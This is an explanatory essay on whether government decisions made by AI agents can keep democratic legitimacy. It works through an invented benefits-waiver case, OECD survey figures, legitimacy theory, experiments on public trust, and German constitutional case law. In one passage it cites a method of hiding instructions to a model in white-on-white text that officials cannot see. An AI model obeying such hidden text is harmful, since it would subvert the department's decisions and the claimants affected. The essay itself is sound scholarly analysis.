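# Can democratically delegated public authority legitimately pass to AI agents?

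## What it means for public authority to pass to an AI agent

Public authority is the state's legal power to make decisions that bind people, such as granting a benefit, refusing a licence or making a rule. Democracies justify this power by tracing it back to voters, who choose a parliament. Parliament passes statutes and controls the government, and ministers direct the officials who deal with citizens. Governments have begun to give some of those officials' work to AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools and take actions over several steps to pursue a goal, without a person directing each step. Nobody elected these systems or appointed them to an office. Constitutional law and political theory both bear on whether their decisions can still count as exercises of the people's power, and the answer depends a good deal on what governments have handed over.

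### From the voter to the official's desk

In a parliamentary system such as Germany's or Britain's, voters elect the members of parliament, which can bring the government down. Parliament also passes the statute that creates a welfare benefit and names who may decide on it, usually a minister or an agency. (Americans elect their president separately from Congress, and the president appoints the heads of agencies, the most senior with the Senate's consent, so agencies there are linked to voters through both Congress and the president.) The minister heads a department of perhaps tens of thousands of people and almost never sees an individual claim. An official far down the hierarchy decides the claim and sends the letter.

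Instructions pass down this line. The statute sets the conditions for the benefit, the minister's regulations fill in the detail, departmental guidance lists what officials should look for, and a team leader may tell an official how to handle a particular file. Officials hold their posts on the understanding that they follow lawful instructions, so voters can change the letters that officials send. After an election, a new majority can soften the rules on recovering debts, and officials in every local office then apply the softer rules.

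Accountability is a duty to explain and justify one's conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. It runs up the chain of delegation. The official answers to a superior, who can overrule or discipline them. The department answers to the minister, the minister to parliament, and members of parliament to the voters at the next election. Courts, auditors and ombudsmen provide checks from outside this chain, so a claimant with a grievance need not wait for an election. Instruction from above and accountability from below depend on each other. A parliament that never learned what happened to its orders would not really govern, and a minister who could not instruct officials would have little to answer for when they went wrong.

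Ministers can already be far removed from the decisions made in the line of delegation. A minister whose department waives ten thousand debts a year may have read none of the files, so the objection that "the minister did not decide" would condemn modern government even without AI. This distance is tolerable because an official makes the decisions. Someone within the line appointed that official and can send them new instructions. The official can recognise and refuse an unlawful instruction, can explain a month later why a particular claimant lost, and can be dismissed.

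An AI agent fits awkwardly into this arrangement. Its instructions consist of written prompts, software settings and access rights, but it runs on a model trained by a supplier, the company that builds or hosts the AI model a government uses. If the supplier installs a newer version, borderline cases may be decided differently even though nobody in the department ordered a change. The agent can generate reasons for officials above it on request, but they can't discipline it with a reprimand or dismissal. Only the people who bought, configured and supervised it can bear consequences.

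### Agents and automated decisions

Computers have issued binding decisions for decades. When a tax authority's program multiplies income by a rate and sends the bill, it makes an automated decision, which is a decision a machine produces without an official deciding the case. Such a program may follow fixed rules that people wrote in advance, and a lawyer can compare each rule with the statute. It may instead use a model that learned patterns from data, which has no comparable list of rules to read.

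*The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, a working paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines AI agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment "with a degree of autonomy", use tools as needed to reach specific goals, and adapt to changing inputs and contexts (quoted in Inria, 2026). In a benefits office, the environment would be case files, correspondence and the payment system. Given the goal of preparing a decision on a claimant's debt, an agent might retrieve the payment history, notice without being told to check that a rent statement is missing, write to ask for it, read the reply and draft a decision.

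AI agents and automated decision-making overlap only in part, since some agents only write drafts, and a program that issues tax bills makes automated decisions without being an agent. The difficult cases are those in the overlap, where the system both works out how to approach a case and decides it.

Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, argue that AI agents are new in their ability to plan. When a system adapts to context and pursues a goal through a sequence of actions, they say, its work begins to resemble the practical judgement of a good administrator, which no one can fully write down as rules. They leave open whether agents have such judgement. But they argue that governing includes being answerable for one's decisions, so some decisions belong to a "non-delegable core" however good the machine's output becomes. If they are right, evidence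 that an agent makes fewer mistakes than officials would not justify delegating those decisions. Theories of legitimacy divide on this premise, and someone who judges public power mainly by its results will not accept it. Engin and colleagues also give weight to results, writing that where a capable system would materially improve outcomes for citizens, declining to use it fails the public too.

### Tool, attributed source, delegate

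The same software can occupy different legal positions. It may be a tool that an official uses, like a calculator or a searchable archive. In that case the official makes the decision and keeps the statutory power, and the software exercises no public authority. A court reviewing the decision asks whether the official considered the relevant facts and applied the right test, and the quality of the tool matters to both questions.

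Attribution, by contrast, means treating an act as legally that of a person or body who did not perform it. Governments rely on it every day. Under the common law's Carltona principle, for example, an official's decision counts as the minister's. If attribution were applied to an AI agent, the agent would produce the outcome and the law would treat it as the official's or the minister's own. The official or minister would keep both the power and the duty to answer for its use. This is a useful legal fiction, but it needs a justification. For human officials, the usual justification is that the minister can instruct and supervise them and must answer to parliament for what they do. How much of that applies to an AI agent is open to argument.

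Delegation goes further, transferring a legal power to another person or body, which then exercises it in its own name. If a statute lets a minister hand licensing to an independent regulator, the regulator signs the licences and defends them in court, and the minister can truthfully tell parliament that the decision was the regulator's. A delegate in this sense must be able to hold a power. An AI agent occupies no office and has no legal personality, so it cannot be sued or called before a committee. Transferring power to it in its own name would therefore need law that does not yet exist in the legal systems at issue here.

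People who say that authority is passing to AI agents therefore seldom mean strict delegation. They mean that an agent chooses the outcomes in practice while an official or minister still formally holds the power. The tool description and the attribution description can both be formally true in that situation. The dispute is over how far practice may depart from the legal description before that description becomes misleading, and what should happen then.

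### The hardship case

An invented case helps show what this means, because German, European Union, American and British law can all be applied to the same facts. A benefits department has paid a claimant too much for a year because it recorded her working hours wrongly. She has spent the money on rent. By statute, the minister may waive repayment of an overpaid benefit if recovery would cause undue hardship.

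Two parts of that sentence are hard to reduce to a calculation. Repaying a debt is nearly always unpleasant, so deciding whether hardship is "undue" requires judging how much a person in the claimant's position should have to bear, and no income threshold in the statute settles that. The word "may" also gives the minister discretion, a power to choose between lawful outcomes by judging the particular case. Even where the hardship is plain, the minister could decline to waive the debt, for instance because the claimant noticed the error and kept quiet.

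The department acquires an AI agent that reads the file, obtains missing documents and prepares a decision with reasons. The software is the same in all three variants, which differ only in what the officials do.

- Variant A: the agent drafts, and an official studies the file and decides.
- Variant B: an official approves 200 drafts an hour, 18 seconds each.
- Variant C: the agent decides, writes to the claimant and stops or starts recovery, while officials check samples.

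Variant A fits the tool description well enough, provided the official studies the file. A claimant cannot tell whether her case went through variant A or variant B, because both require an official's sign-off, the approval of a decision that an AI system has prepared, before a letter goes out. But in variant B the official spends 18 seconds on each case, which is enough time to read a name, a sum and a proposed outcome, and hardly enough to open a bank statement. Variant B attracts the department because it is faster. If studying a file properly takes half an hour, an official settles 14 cases in a seven-hour day under variant A and approves 1,400 under variant B. Whether approval at that speed counts as a decision depends partly on evidence about how people behave when they check machine output, and partly on what each legal system requires of the person who signs.

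In variant C, no official decides the claimant's case, so the department can no longer describe the agent as a tool. It must find either a rule that attributes the agent's output to the minister or a statute that allows the agent to make the decision. Decisions also affect claimants sooner. If officials check one case in fifty, no human has read the decisions in the other forty-nine, and even in the case they check, deductions from the claimant's income may have begun before an official reaches her file.

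Variant B keeps a person involved in every case, but variant C may give the department a better picture of how the agent performs overall. A checker in variant C who spends half an hour on each sampled file may discover that the agent consistently underestimates the cost of caring for a disabled child. The approver in variant B, who spends 18 seconds on each draft, probably will not. The claimant has an interest in both human involvement and the department's understanding of the agent, so the variants should not be ranked simply as good, worse and worst.

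### How far governments have moved

The OECD's *Governing with agentic AI*, a September 2026 statement by the organisation's working group on the subject, describes a shift from tools that answer questions and support decisions to systems that act in pursuit of goals. The group uses "agentic AI" to mean several co-ordinated agents that divide up a task and pursue complex objectives over long periods with minimal human supervision, while a person sets the goal and the boundaries. Its members come from governments in different parts of the world and write for themselves, not for the OECD. They agree that such systems could be of real value to the public, and that capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them. The statement provides their informed view of the direction of change, but no count of the agents in use.

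Some proposed uses come close to the hardship case. The World Economic Forum (2026) recommends that governments concentrate on eligibility assessment, fraud detection, permit issuance and document processing. It quotes Manuel Kilian, head of the Global Government Technology Centre in Berlin, on moving "from automating individual tasks to delivering entire outcomes". Delivering the entire outcome of a hardship application, including the payment instruction, would be variant C. This is advocacy, so it mainly shows what governments are being urged to do rather than what they have done.

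Official figures suggest a more limited role for AI. According to the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), 35 of the 36 member countries surveyed use AI somewhere in government. Between the 2023 and 2025 editions of the survey, the share of countries using it in public services rose from 67% to 75%, and the share using it for internal processes rose from 70% to 86%. Countries mostly use generative AI, the kind that produces text, to assist staff. Twenty use it to support public servants in their work, and 15 use it to generate reports or summaries that inform decisions. Those uses are closer to variant A than to variant C.

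The figures include all types of AI and don't list agents separately. They cover 2023 and 2024, before most of today's agents existed. Germany and the United States did not take part, so the figures omit two of the legal systems that matter most here.

Only 14 of the 36 countries in the survey require a risk assessment before a system goes into use, and 11 audit systems afterwards. Six publish an open register of the algorithms their governments use, and three require agencies to record their AI uses in a central repository. Seven have an accountability framework for misuse or errors involving generative AI. In most of these countries, a member of parliament could not look up whether an agent had a part in hardship decisions, which makes it hard to ask the minister about it. Accountability to parliament can therefore fail because there is no public list of the systems in use.

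In October 2026, an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture said that cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). This is one official's remark, not department or government policy, but it suggests how variant A could become variant B, and variant B variant C, without any legislature voting for the change. If the number of cases stays the same while the number of officials falls, the time available for each file shrinks until the remaining staff can only check samples.

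## What makes an official decision democratically legitimate

A department that gradually moves from variant A to variant C without a vote in parliament may not be breaking any law. The statute lets "the minister" waive the debt, and courts may not yet have ruled on how much of the minister's work an AI agent can do. But a lawful decision can still lack legitimacy. People use that word both for a moral standard and for a fact about public opinion.

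### Lawful, justified and accepted

A decision is legal if a valid rule gives the decision-maker the power to make it and the decision-maker follows the required procedure. It is morally legitimate if the state has a right to impose it, and on many accounts people then have a duty to comply even when they think it is wrong. The sociologist Max Weber instead called a regime legitimate when the people living under it believe that it is, whether from tradition, faith in a leader or trust in its legality (*Political Legitimacy*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2010).

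Legality, moral legitimacy and public belief in legitimacy do not always coincide. Suppose parliament authorises an AI agent to refuse waivers using a method that only the supplier may inspect. Unless the constitution forbids such a statute, the refusals are legal. A claimant who receives an ordinary refusal letter from the department will probably accept it. One can still argue that the state has no right to take money from her on grounds that nobody in the state can examine.

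Moral legitimacy also differs from justice. In the philosopher John Rawls's account, legitimacy is a weaker standard than justice, so a legitimate institution can reach an unjust result. If an official misjudges the claimant's rent, the decision is a bad one, but the claimant must still repay unless she wins an appeal. An agent's mistakes therefore don't by themselves show that its decisions lack legitimacy, since officials make mistakes too, and a low error rate doesn't show that its decisions are legitimate.

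### Input, throughput and output

Political scientists sort the sources of legitimacy by where in the process they arise. According to Scharpf (2004), in *Legitimationskonzepte jenseits des Nationalstaats*, a democratic government can justify a decision that goes against someone's wishes or interests by appealing either to the collective preferences of the governed, which is input legitimacy, or to their common interests, which is output legitimacy. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, adds throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the process between input and output is efficient, accountable, transparent and open to consultation. Schmidt describes input as government by the people, output as government for the people, and throughput as government with the people.

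In the hardship case, input legitimacy comes from the elected parliament that passed the waiver statute and from the minister who answers to it. Output legitimacy depends on whether waivers reach the claimants who need them in time to help. Throughput legitimacy depends on how the department treats the claimant during the process, for example whether it hears her side, gives her reasons and lets her appeal.

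Not all legal systems let strength in one of the three sources of legitimacy make up for weakness in another. An AI agent could improve results without any change to the statute, but under German constitutional law, for instance, legitimacy also depends on a democratic link to the person who decides. Scharpf's account limits such trade-offs too, because both input and output arguments rely on institutions that make rulers depend on the ruled. Voters cannot remove judges or central bankers, but Scharpf (2009) argues in *Legitimacy in the Multilevel European Polity* that courts and central banks still work "in the shadow of democratic majorities", or at least of the people's power to make a constitution. On this view, good results can support an unelected decision-maker only while voters keep some way of taking the power back.

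### The publicity argument

Political theorists have built a more direct challenge on the work of Thomas Christiano, a philosopher of democracy. It concerns models that learn patterns from data. The argument runs as follows:

1. Officials and courts have authority because they carry out what the elected lawmaker decided, so their decisions must serve the lawmaker's ends.
2. A decision must therefore rest on reasons that connect the law to the facts of the particular case.
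3. The person affected, and others with a stake in the decision, must be able to learn and understand those reasons.
4. A learned model sorts people by their statistical resemblance to earlier cases, through operations that nobody can fully explain.
5. Decisions that such a model determines are therefore not democratically legitimate, even if they are accurate.

The third premise is a principle of publicity, which requires that citizens be able to see that the state treats them as equals. Christiano justifies this requirement on the grounds that people disagree about what justice requires, make mistakes and favour their own interests. Publicity in this sense is narrower than open government. It protects the people subject to a decision and allows some secrecy, such as a closed hearing for a child.

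On this view, accuracy isn't enough, as two examples show. A judge who convicts a defendant on the toss of a coin acts wrongly even if the defendant is guilty. The police may fine a driver because they measured the car's speed, but not because the car is a sports car and sports cars speed more often. A model that refuses the claimant a waiver because people with similar records usually managed to repay would treat her like the sports car driver.

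### Testing the premises

The first premise is the least controversial, but it is hard to apply. The waiver statute has at least two aims, to spare people undue hardship and to recover public money, and parliament didn't set the balance between them. Whoever decides cases has to set it, and so makes a little law. An agent that decides thousands of cases does this on a much larger scale. It may also bring its own moral leanings, which Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, found to differ between language models.

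The second and third premises also cause trouble for human officials. An official may refuse a waiver out of habit or dislike and then write a respectable reason in the file. Officials sometimes profile people by group. Nobody can directly check an official's actual reasons, and as Engel observes, the human brain is at least as opaque as a language model. Engel adds that people have thousands of years of practice dealing with human decision-makers and no comparable practice with models. A lawyer questioning an official, for example, knows roughly what evasion, fatigue and prejudice look like.

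The fourth premise is partly out of date. It describes a classifier, such as software that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending without giving grounds. The agent in the hardship case, by contrast, reads the file and drafts a decision that cites the statute, the rent and the bank statement. The draft gives the reasons that the second premise requires, but they may not be what produced the outcome. A language model can write equally fluent justifications for granting and refusing a waiver, so fluency is no evidence that the stated reasons produced the decision.

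Much therefore depends on what "based on reasons" means. If the stated reasons must be the ones that actually caused the decision, many officials' decisions fail along with the agent's. If the stated reasons need only justify the decision, and a court can strike it down when they don't, a well-drafted decision by an agent might pass. Defenders of the publicity argument need a standard between these two, perhaps that the decision would reliably have been different if the stated reasons hadn't held.

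A department can test an agent for hidden bias by submitting the same file many times, changing only the claimant's name or postcode, and checking whether the outcome changes while the stated reasons stay the same. Engel considers such experiments effectively the only way to learn how a frontier model works, though researchers who study models' internal workings would disagree that it is the only way. A department can't run this test on an official, who would remember the first file. But a hidden bias in an agent affects every claimant in the country, not just one official's caseload.

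Older software avoids most of the difficulty. Suppose a program waives the debt whenever a household has less than a set sum left after rent. The rule fits in one sentence and the claimant can check the arithmetic herself, so the program easily passes the publicity test. But it may fail the first premise, because a parliament that wrote "undue hardship" instead of a figure presumably wanted someone to look at the case. A department that replaces that judgement with a threshold loses some of what the statute was for.

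Officials have never had to give reasons for some steps in their work. A police officer who matches a driver to the photograph on a licence isn't expected to explain how, so nobody loses an explanation when a model does the matching instead. By the same reasoning, an agent may read a handwritten rent receipt without explaining how it recognised the numbers. But officials used to justify the step from the rent to "no undue hardship".

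The argument's proponents end with a softer position than its four premises and conclusion suggest. They accept that not every decision needs accessible reasons of its own, so long as the surrounding institutions are public and give reasons. They require the authority to justify openly its choice to use the model, and they require appeals to go to people, not to another automated process. Variant C could meet both conditions. But a claimant who doesn't know why she lost can't tell whether an appeal is worthwhile, so the appeal route works properly only if she gets reasons for her own case. Open justification is also harder to achieve than it sounds, since few countries publish a list of the algorithms their governments use.

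### The case from better results

Someone who judges authority by its results can accept the first premise and reject the conclusion. If officials exist to carry out the statute and an AI agent carries it out better, insisting on officials defeats the lawmaker's purpose.

The philosopher Joseph Raz's "service conception" of authority offers a basis for this view. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, an authority is legitimate when people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. Raz was writing about authorities that direct people's conduct, so the idea needs some adapting. The state already has reasons to spare claimants in real hardship and to recover money from the rest. Using an agent would be justified if the department acted better on those reasons by relying on the agent than by leaving each file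 to an official.

Engel points out that modern states often fail to apply their own rules, and that this can affect some groups more than others. In the hardship case, a long backlog would favour claimants with a persistent adviser, while others gave up and repaid. Two officials may also read the same bank statement and disagree about whether the hardship is undue. An agent working from a single set of instructions could shorten the wait and reduce such disagreement, provided it reaches the same answer each time it reads the same file. Claimants would then be treated more equally as well as more quickly, which someone who cares about publicity also has reason to want.

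It is hard to show that the agent decides better than officials do. Arithmetic can be checked against a right answer, but a finding of undue hardship can mostly be checked only against what officials decided before. An agent that matches those decisions perfectly has copied the officials' mistakes as well as their good judgments. Consistency does not show that decisions are correct either, since an agent can apply the same wrong reading of the statute to every claimant. Consistency can also be easy to disrupt. Engel describes how a person could hide an instruction to the model in white letters on a white page, where the software would read it but a supervising official would not see it.

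Even when an AI agent improves results, relying on it can also erode the expertise that made those results possible. Once officials stop deciding hardship cases, fewer people in the department will know enough to notice the agent's mistakes. The legal scholars Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron have argued that, in the United States, expertise is part of why legislatures give agencies power.

A deeper objection is that citizens also decide what counts as a good result. In *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, Lazar and Cuéllar (2025) argue that people use democracy to work out together which goals to value, not just to reach a standard of welfare that has already been set. They don't conclude that citizens must take part in everything, because they also value delegation for letting governments draw on expertise and divide up the work. The case from results is therefore strongest where the public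 has settled the goal and only needs it to be reached. The waiver statute only partly fits that description.

### A tax experiment on having a say

Whether people value having a say for its own sake or for what it gets them is partly an empirical question. Engel, Mittone and Morreale (2023), in *Outcomes or participation?*, tested this in a laboratory at the University of Trento in Italy. They planned for 134 participants but ran out of eligible volunteers and ended with 98, nearly all students. The experiment did not involve AI.

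Each participant could earn 100 units of experimental money by moving sliders on a screen. The rules set a tax of 30 units, but nobody checked payments or punished those who paid less. The tax went to public bodies from a list of ten, including the Red Cross, the local hospital, the army and the tax authority, and participants marked the ones they found acceptable. Under the default regime, a random draw picked the recipient. The three alternatives gave participants a say: the money went to the most popular body, was shared among the top three, or was divided among all the bodies in proportion to their support. Participants stated how much they would pay to escape the random draw and how much tax they would pay under each regime.

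Both outcomes and participation affected how much tax participants paid. Each additional body that a participant found acceptable was associated with about one more unit of tax. Average payments were 4.3 units under the random draw, 8.2 when the winner took everything, 10.9 when the top three shared and 11.5 under proportional shares. But participants wanted to escape the random draw mostly because they wanted good outcomes. They offered more to leave it when they themselves approved of the bodies they expected to be popular.

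Engel and colleagues conclude that participation also has an effect of its own, because the differences between regimes stayed the same when they controlled for this match between a participant's tastes and the expected winners. That test is weak evidence. Every participant stated a tax for all four regimes, and the match is fixed for each participant, so controlling for it could not have changed the differences. Another result supports the conclusion better. The effect of having a say did not vary significantly with the number of bodies a participant found acceptable, although with 98 people the experiment could easily have missed a moderate variation. In *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Engel reports only that people sought influence to get the outcomes they wanted.

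Evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that people who come to see their government as more legitimate do not always comply with it more. *Participation, legitimacy and fiscal capacity in weak states* examines participatory budgeting, in which residents help decide how to spend public money. The programme had a lasting positive effect on participants' belief that their government was legitimate, but on average they paid no more tax. Compliance rose among supporters of the governing party and fell among other participants.

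### A survey experiment on AI in government

In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) treat the state's use of AI as a principal-agent problem, in which one party acts for another who cannot fully watch or control it. They expected the public to worry about whether anyone can understand the AI's decisions (assessability), whether government could manage without it (dependency), and whether people can challenge its decisions (contestability).

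They registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance and recruited a British sample from the online panel Prolific, balanced by sex, age and political affiliation. The analysis covers 1,198 people. Each read three short descriptions, one each of tax administration, welfare benefits and bail decisions. Each description was randomly assigned to feature human staff, AI with its benefits, or AI with its benefits and one of the three risks. After each description, participants rated their trust in government and their sense of losing control over its decisions on scales from 1 to 7.

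| Description | Trust in government | Sense of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Human staff | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | 3.72 | 4.50 |
| AI with benefits and dependency | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI with benefits and weak contestability | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| AI with benefits and weak assessability | 2.66 | 5.43 |

Even the favourable description of AI increased respondents' sense of lost control, though it also increased their trust. People can apparently think that a government works better and still feel that they have less control over it. When the description included a risk, trust fell below the level for human staff, and between 66% and 71% of respondents wanted government to use less AI.

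Wuttke and colleagues draw a "failure-by-success" hypothesis from this. They propose that early efficiency gains win support, so governments use more AI, but wider use then makes the dependency and loss of control more visible, and trust falls. The experiment is consistent with this hypothesis, but the researchers did not observe the sequence itself, because participants read different descriptions on a single occasion and were not followed through years of growing use.

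The wording of the descriptions also matters. In the welfare description for contestability, officials formally approve every decision but have too many to review, and the AI hears the first appeal. This is close to variant B with automated appeals added. The tax version calls the result "a dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". Readers who react badly to that may be reacting to the language, or to a plainly bad system, as much as to AI. In the welfare descriptions alone, which are closest to the hardship case, only weak assessability lowered trust by a statistically significant amount. The drops for dependency and contestability could be due to chance, although all three risks clearly increased the sense of lost control.

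### Why public acceptance does not settle the matter

Governments have good practical reasons to care about such findings. In Scharpf's view, belief in legitimacy allows a state to be both effective and liberal, because people who accept decisions they dislike don't need constant policing. But acceptance is weak evidence that a decision deserves it. People can accept a system because they don't know how it works, and the claimant can't tell from her letter whether an official spent half an hour on her file or 18 seconds. Governments also shape what people believe about them, so if acceptance were enough, a department could make its agent legitimate by advertising it well. Engel notes that governments could also use AI to tailor persuasive messages to each reader.

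Majorities can also be comfortable with arrangements that burden other people. A survey of the general public mostly records the views of people who will never ask for a debt waiver, and those who depend on such decisions may have better grounds for distrust. Public rejection does not prove a system illegitimate any more than acceptance proves it legitimate, because the public might turn against a fair and careful system after one notorious error.

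The political theorist David Beetham argues that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, which is different from people believing it is legitimate. On this view, the survey's trust scores matter less than the reasons for distrust it reveals. If people think they should be able to understand and contest a decision, a department that puts an agent in charge of waivers owes them an answer on both points, no matter how many of them say they trust it.

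## The German chain of democratic legitimation

German constitutional law requires a tie between voters and officials, and the Federal Constitutional Court has struck down statutes that broke it. Article 20(2) of the Basic Law, the German constitution, provides that "all state authority emanates from the people", who exercise it through elections and votes and through separate legislative, executive and judicial bodies. Article 79(3) protects this principle from any amendment, as *Principle of Democracy Watered Down by the Federal Constitutional Court* stresses, so whether parliament can delegate decisions to AI agents depends on how Article 20(2) is interpreted. If it requires a human office-holder behind every binding decision, no majority in parliament can let an AI agent decide. If it requires only that the people keep effective influence over such decisions, parliament has some room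 to choose the means.

German scholars of public law have paid rather little attention to legitimacy in the broad sense, which combines moral standards and public acceptance. Klafki (2024) observes in *Patterns of Legitimacy* that they work mainly with "legitimation", a formal concept built from legal ties, hierarchy and rights of control. A survey of whether claimants trust an AI agent would therefore not show whether its decisions have legitimation.

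### Appointment, instruction and the level they must reach

Kley, in *Kontexte der Demokratie*, traces the theory behind the case law to Roman Herzog and Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde, two law professors who became judges of the court. Böckenförde requires every exercise of state power to lead back to the people. The constitution provides part of this link by setting up an executive with its own tasks. That shows that there may be officials, but not that a particular official may decide a particular claimant's debt. Böckenförde bases that authority on how officials get their posts and what controls their decisions.

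On the court's definition, officials have full personal legitimation if the people or parliament elected them, or if they were appointed by someone who already has it and who answers to parliament. Each appointment therefore depends on an earlier appointment or election, which explains the image of a chain. Voters elect the Bundestag, the federal parliament. The Bundestag elects the chancellor, who chooses the ministers, and appointments continue down through the authorities to the official who handles the hardship case. A retired judge who decided benefits cases without being appointed would have no personal legitimation, however good the decisions were.

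Substantive legitimation concerns what officials do. Parliament's statutes bind them, and ministers can instruct and supervise them. The court insists on this power to instruct because a government can take responsibility before parliament only for decisions it can determine.

Personal and substantive legitimation must together reach a sufficient "level of legitimation". The court held in 1995 that the effectiveness of the legitimation matters, not its form, and the required level can vary with the kind of power. Böckenförde accepted that more of one type could partly make up for less of the other, but not that either could be missing entirely. Judges are the standard example. No minister may tell a judge how to decide, so a judge's substantive legitimation comes only from a strict duty to follow the statute, but the judge's appointment still leads back to the people. An AI agent would have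 plenty of instructions but no appointment.

### Three decisions of the Constitutional Court

In 1990, the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a Hamburg statute that gave foreign residents a vote in elections to the city's district assemblies (BVerfGE 83, 60, cited by volume and page of the court's official reports). The court held that these assemblies exercised state power, that their authority therefore had to come from "the people" of Article 20(2), and that "the people" meant German citizens.

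The definition of state power is the part of the ruling with lasting relevance for AI agents. It covers all official action that has the character of a decision. Refusing the claimant a waiver plainly qualifies. Asking her for a missing rent statement probably doesn't, because the request settles nothing, unless it comes with a warning that her application will fail if she misses the deadline.

BVerfGE 93, 37, from 1995, is the strictest of the decisions. Schleswig-Holstein had given staff councils, which represent public employees, a say in practically all internal measures of an authority. When the authority and the council could not agree, a conciliation board decided, and nobody could give the board instructions. The court objected that power was passing to people outside the chain, and it graded the remedy by how much each measure affected the authority's public tasks:

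- On matters that mainly concern working conditions, such as the timing of breaks, the board may have the last word.
- On matters that also affect public tasks to more than a slight degree, the board may decide only by a "double majority", unless an authority answerable to parliament can call the case in and decide it.
- On matters with a considerable effect on public tasks, such as the appointment of civil servants, the board may only recommend. The accountable authority must keep the right of final decision.

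A double majority means that most members of the board have full personal legitimation and that most of those members support the decision. On a board of seven with four such members, a four-to-three decision is valid if at least three of those four support it, but invalid if only two do.

The court was less strict in 1959, when it upheld a Bremen statute on staff councils without requiring a right of final decision in the personnel matters of ordinary employees, according to the Verwaltungsgericht Bremen, the city's administrative court. The stricter approach has lasted. In *Empfehlende Wirkung des Einigungsstellenbeschlusses in Personalangelegenheiten von Arbeitnehmern*, a case from Saarbrücken, the Federal Administrative Court (2019) held that a board's ruling on such matters is only a recommendation, whether or not the employee exercises sovereign powers.

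The court's reasoning in these cases is that a government cannot answer for a decision it cannot determine. That could hold for decisions made by software too, even though the members of a conciliation board have their own interests and compete with the authority for power, while an agent has no constituency to serve. The reasoning does not depend on such rivalry. If it applies to agents, hardship decisions belong in the strictest class, because making them is the department's public task rather than an internal matter.

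The Federal Constitutional Court loosened the rules in 2002 (BVerfGE 107, 59). The case concerned two water boards in the Ruhr region, the Emschergenossenschaft and the Lippeverband, which belong to their members, including municipalities and companies that use the water. A 1990 reform had allowed employees to name representatives to some of the boards' governing bodies. These representatives took part in binding decisions, although no chain of legitimation connected them to the German people.

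In its *Lippeverband* decision (2002), the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the arrangement under review and held that, outside direct state administration and local government, Article 20(2) of the Basic Law allows bodies whose decision-makers lack full personal legitimation. Parliament may set up self-governing bodies for particular public tasks to give the people affected a real say and to draw on outside expertise. To ensure that the people as a whole keep decisive influence, the court required that a statute define the body's tasks and powers in sufficient detail and that officials with personal legitimation supervise it.

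### Kley's historical criticism

Kley lists further cases in which the court accepted some substitute for the chain, including those on the chambers of notaries and the film funding agency, and complains that nobody can tell what criteria it uses to choose them. More fundamentally, Kley argues that the idea of a chain is older than democracy and suits it badly. After 1815, European monarchists defended their kings by arguing that a God-given right to rule passed down the dynasty. The Catholic Church similarly traces the authority of its bishops back to the apostles through a series of consecrations by the laying on of hands. Kley finds the origin of the court's phrase "uninterrupted chain" in an 1896 letter in which Pope Leo XIII declared Anglican ordinations void because a defect of form had broken the succession.

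Kley argues that if legitimation passes by contact, officials can have it in full whatever they then do, so too much counts as legitimate. Kley compares this to the touch of King Midas, which turned even his bread to gold. In a case decided in 2012, for example, a statute had let a small committee of the Bundestag exercise parliament's rights over the euro rescue fund. Every committee member was an elected member of parliament, so the chain was perfect, but the court still found most of the arrangement unconstitutional because it shut out the other members. Kley would end the chain at the government. Below that point, decisions would draw their legitimacy from the statutes that bind officials, from principles such as proportionality, from the courts that enforce both, and from open political debate.

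An idea's monarchical origin does not refute it, since parliaments also began as assemblies that kings summoned. Kley acknowledges that the German chain starts from living voters, not from God or a founding ancestor. The legal scholar Matthias Jestaedt, whom Kley quotes as a defender of Böckenförde's model, considers it far superior to its rivals at explaining the constitution in force. Kley's claim that the substantive link has no independent weight in the court's practice is also hard to reconcile with the 1995 decision, in which the conciliation board's freedom from instructions was a large part of the court's objection.

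Kley wrote about independent agencies, but the argument also applies to AI agents. If Kley is right, an agent's decision would not be illegitimate merely because the agent was never appointed, and an official's flawless appointment would do little to make a decision legitimate. The official in variant B, for example, is connected to the people by an unbroken chain of legitimation but approves a draft every 18 seconds.

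### The reservation for public servants

Article 33(4) of the Basic Law also requires the state, as a rule, to entrust the regular exercise of sovereign powers to public servants who stand in a relationship of service and loyalty under public law. This mainly means career civil servants, who may not strike and whom the state can dismiss only on narrow grounds. They must obey instructions and tell their superiors when they think an instruction is unlawful.

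The words "as a rule" allow exceptions, and ordinary employees perform some sovereign tasks. In 2012 the court even accepted that staff of a publicly owned company could restrain patients in a secure psychiatric hospital in Hesse. But it required a reason connected with the task and held that saving money alone is not enough. A department that replaced officials with an agent only because it could no longer afford them would struggle to meet that standard.

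It is debatable whether Article 33(4) applies to machines. The article was written to divide work between civil servants and other employees, and it does not mention equipment. On one reading, a department may therefore automate as much as it likes so long as civil servants remain in charge of the equipment. The other reading is based on the clause's purpose, which is to tie coercive power to people who owe the state loyalty and can object to an unlawful order. If software decided nearly every case, such people would handle only the exceptions. Not all benefits work counts as sovereign power in this sense, but demanding money back from a claimant and deducting it from her income are hard to describe as anything else.

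### Office-holder or instrument

Raji (2023), in *Künstliche Intelligenz im öffentlichen Sektor*, divides the state's use of AI into five steps of increasing automation: assisted, partial, checked, delegated and fully automated decisions. Raji counts democratic legitimation among the constitutional limits on that use. The dispute is over whether the chain of legitimation breaks at any of these steps.

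The argument that AI agents break the chain starts from the requirement that every binding decision have a decision-maker whom someone in the chain has appointed. An appointment gives a person duties, and an agent can't owe any, so installing one isn't an appointment. When an agent chooses the outcome, the state is therefore exercising power through something that holds no office, and the personal link is missing.

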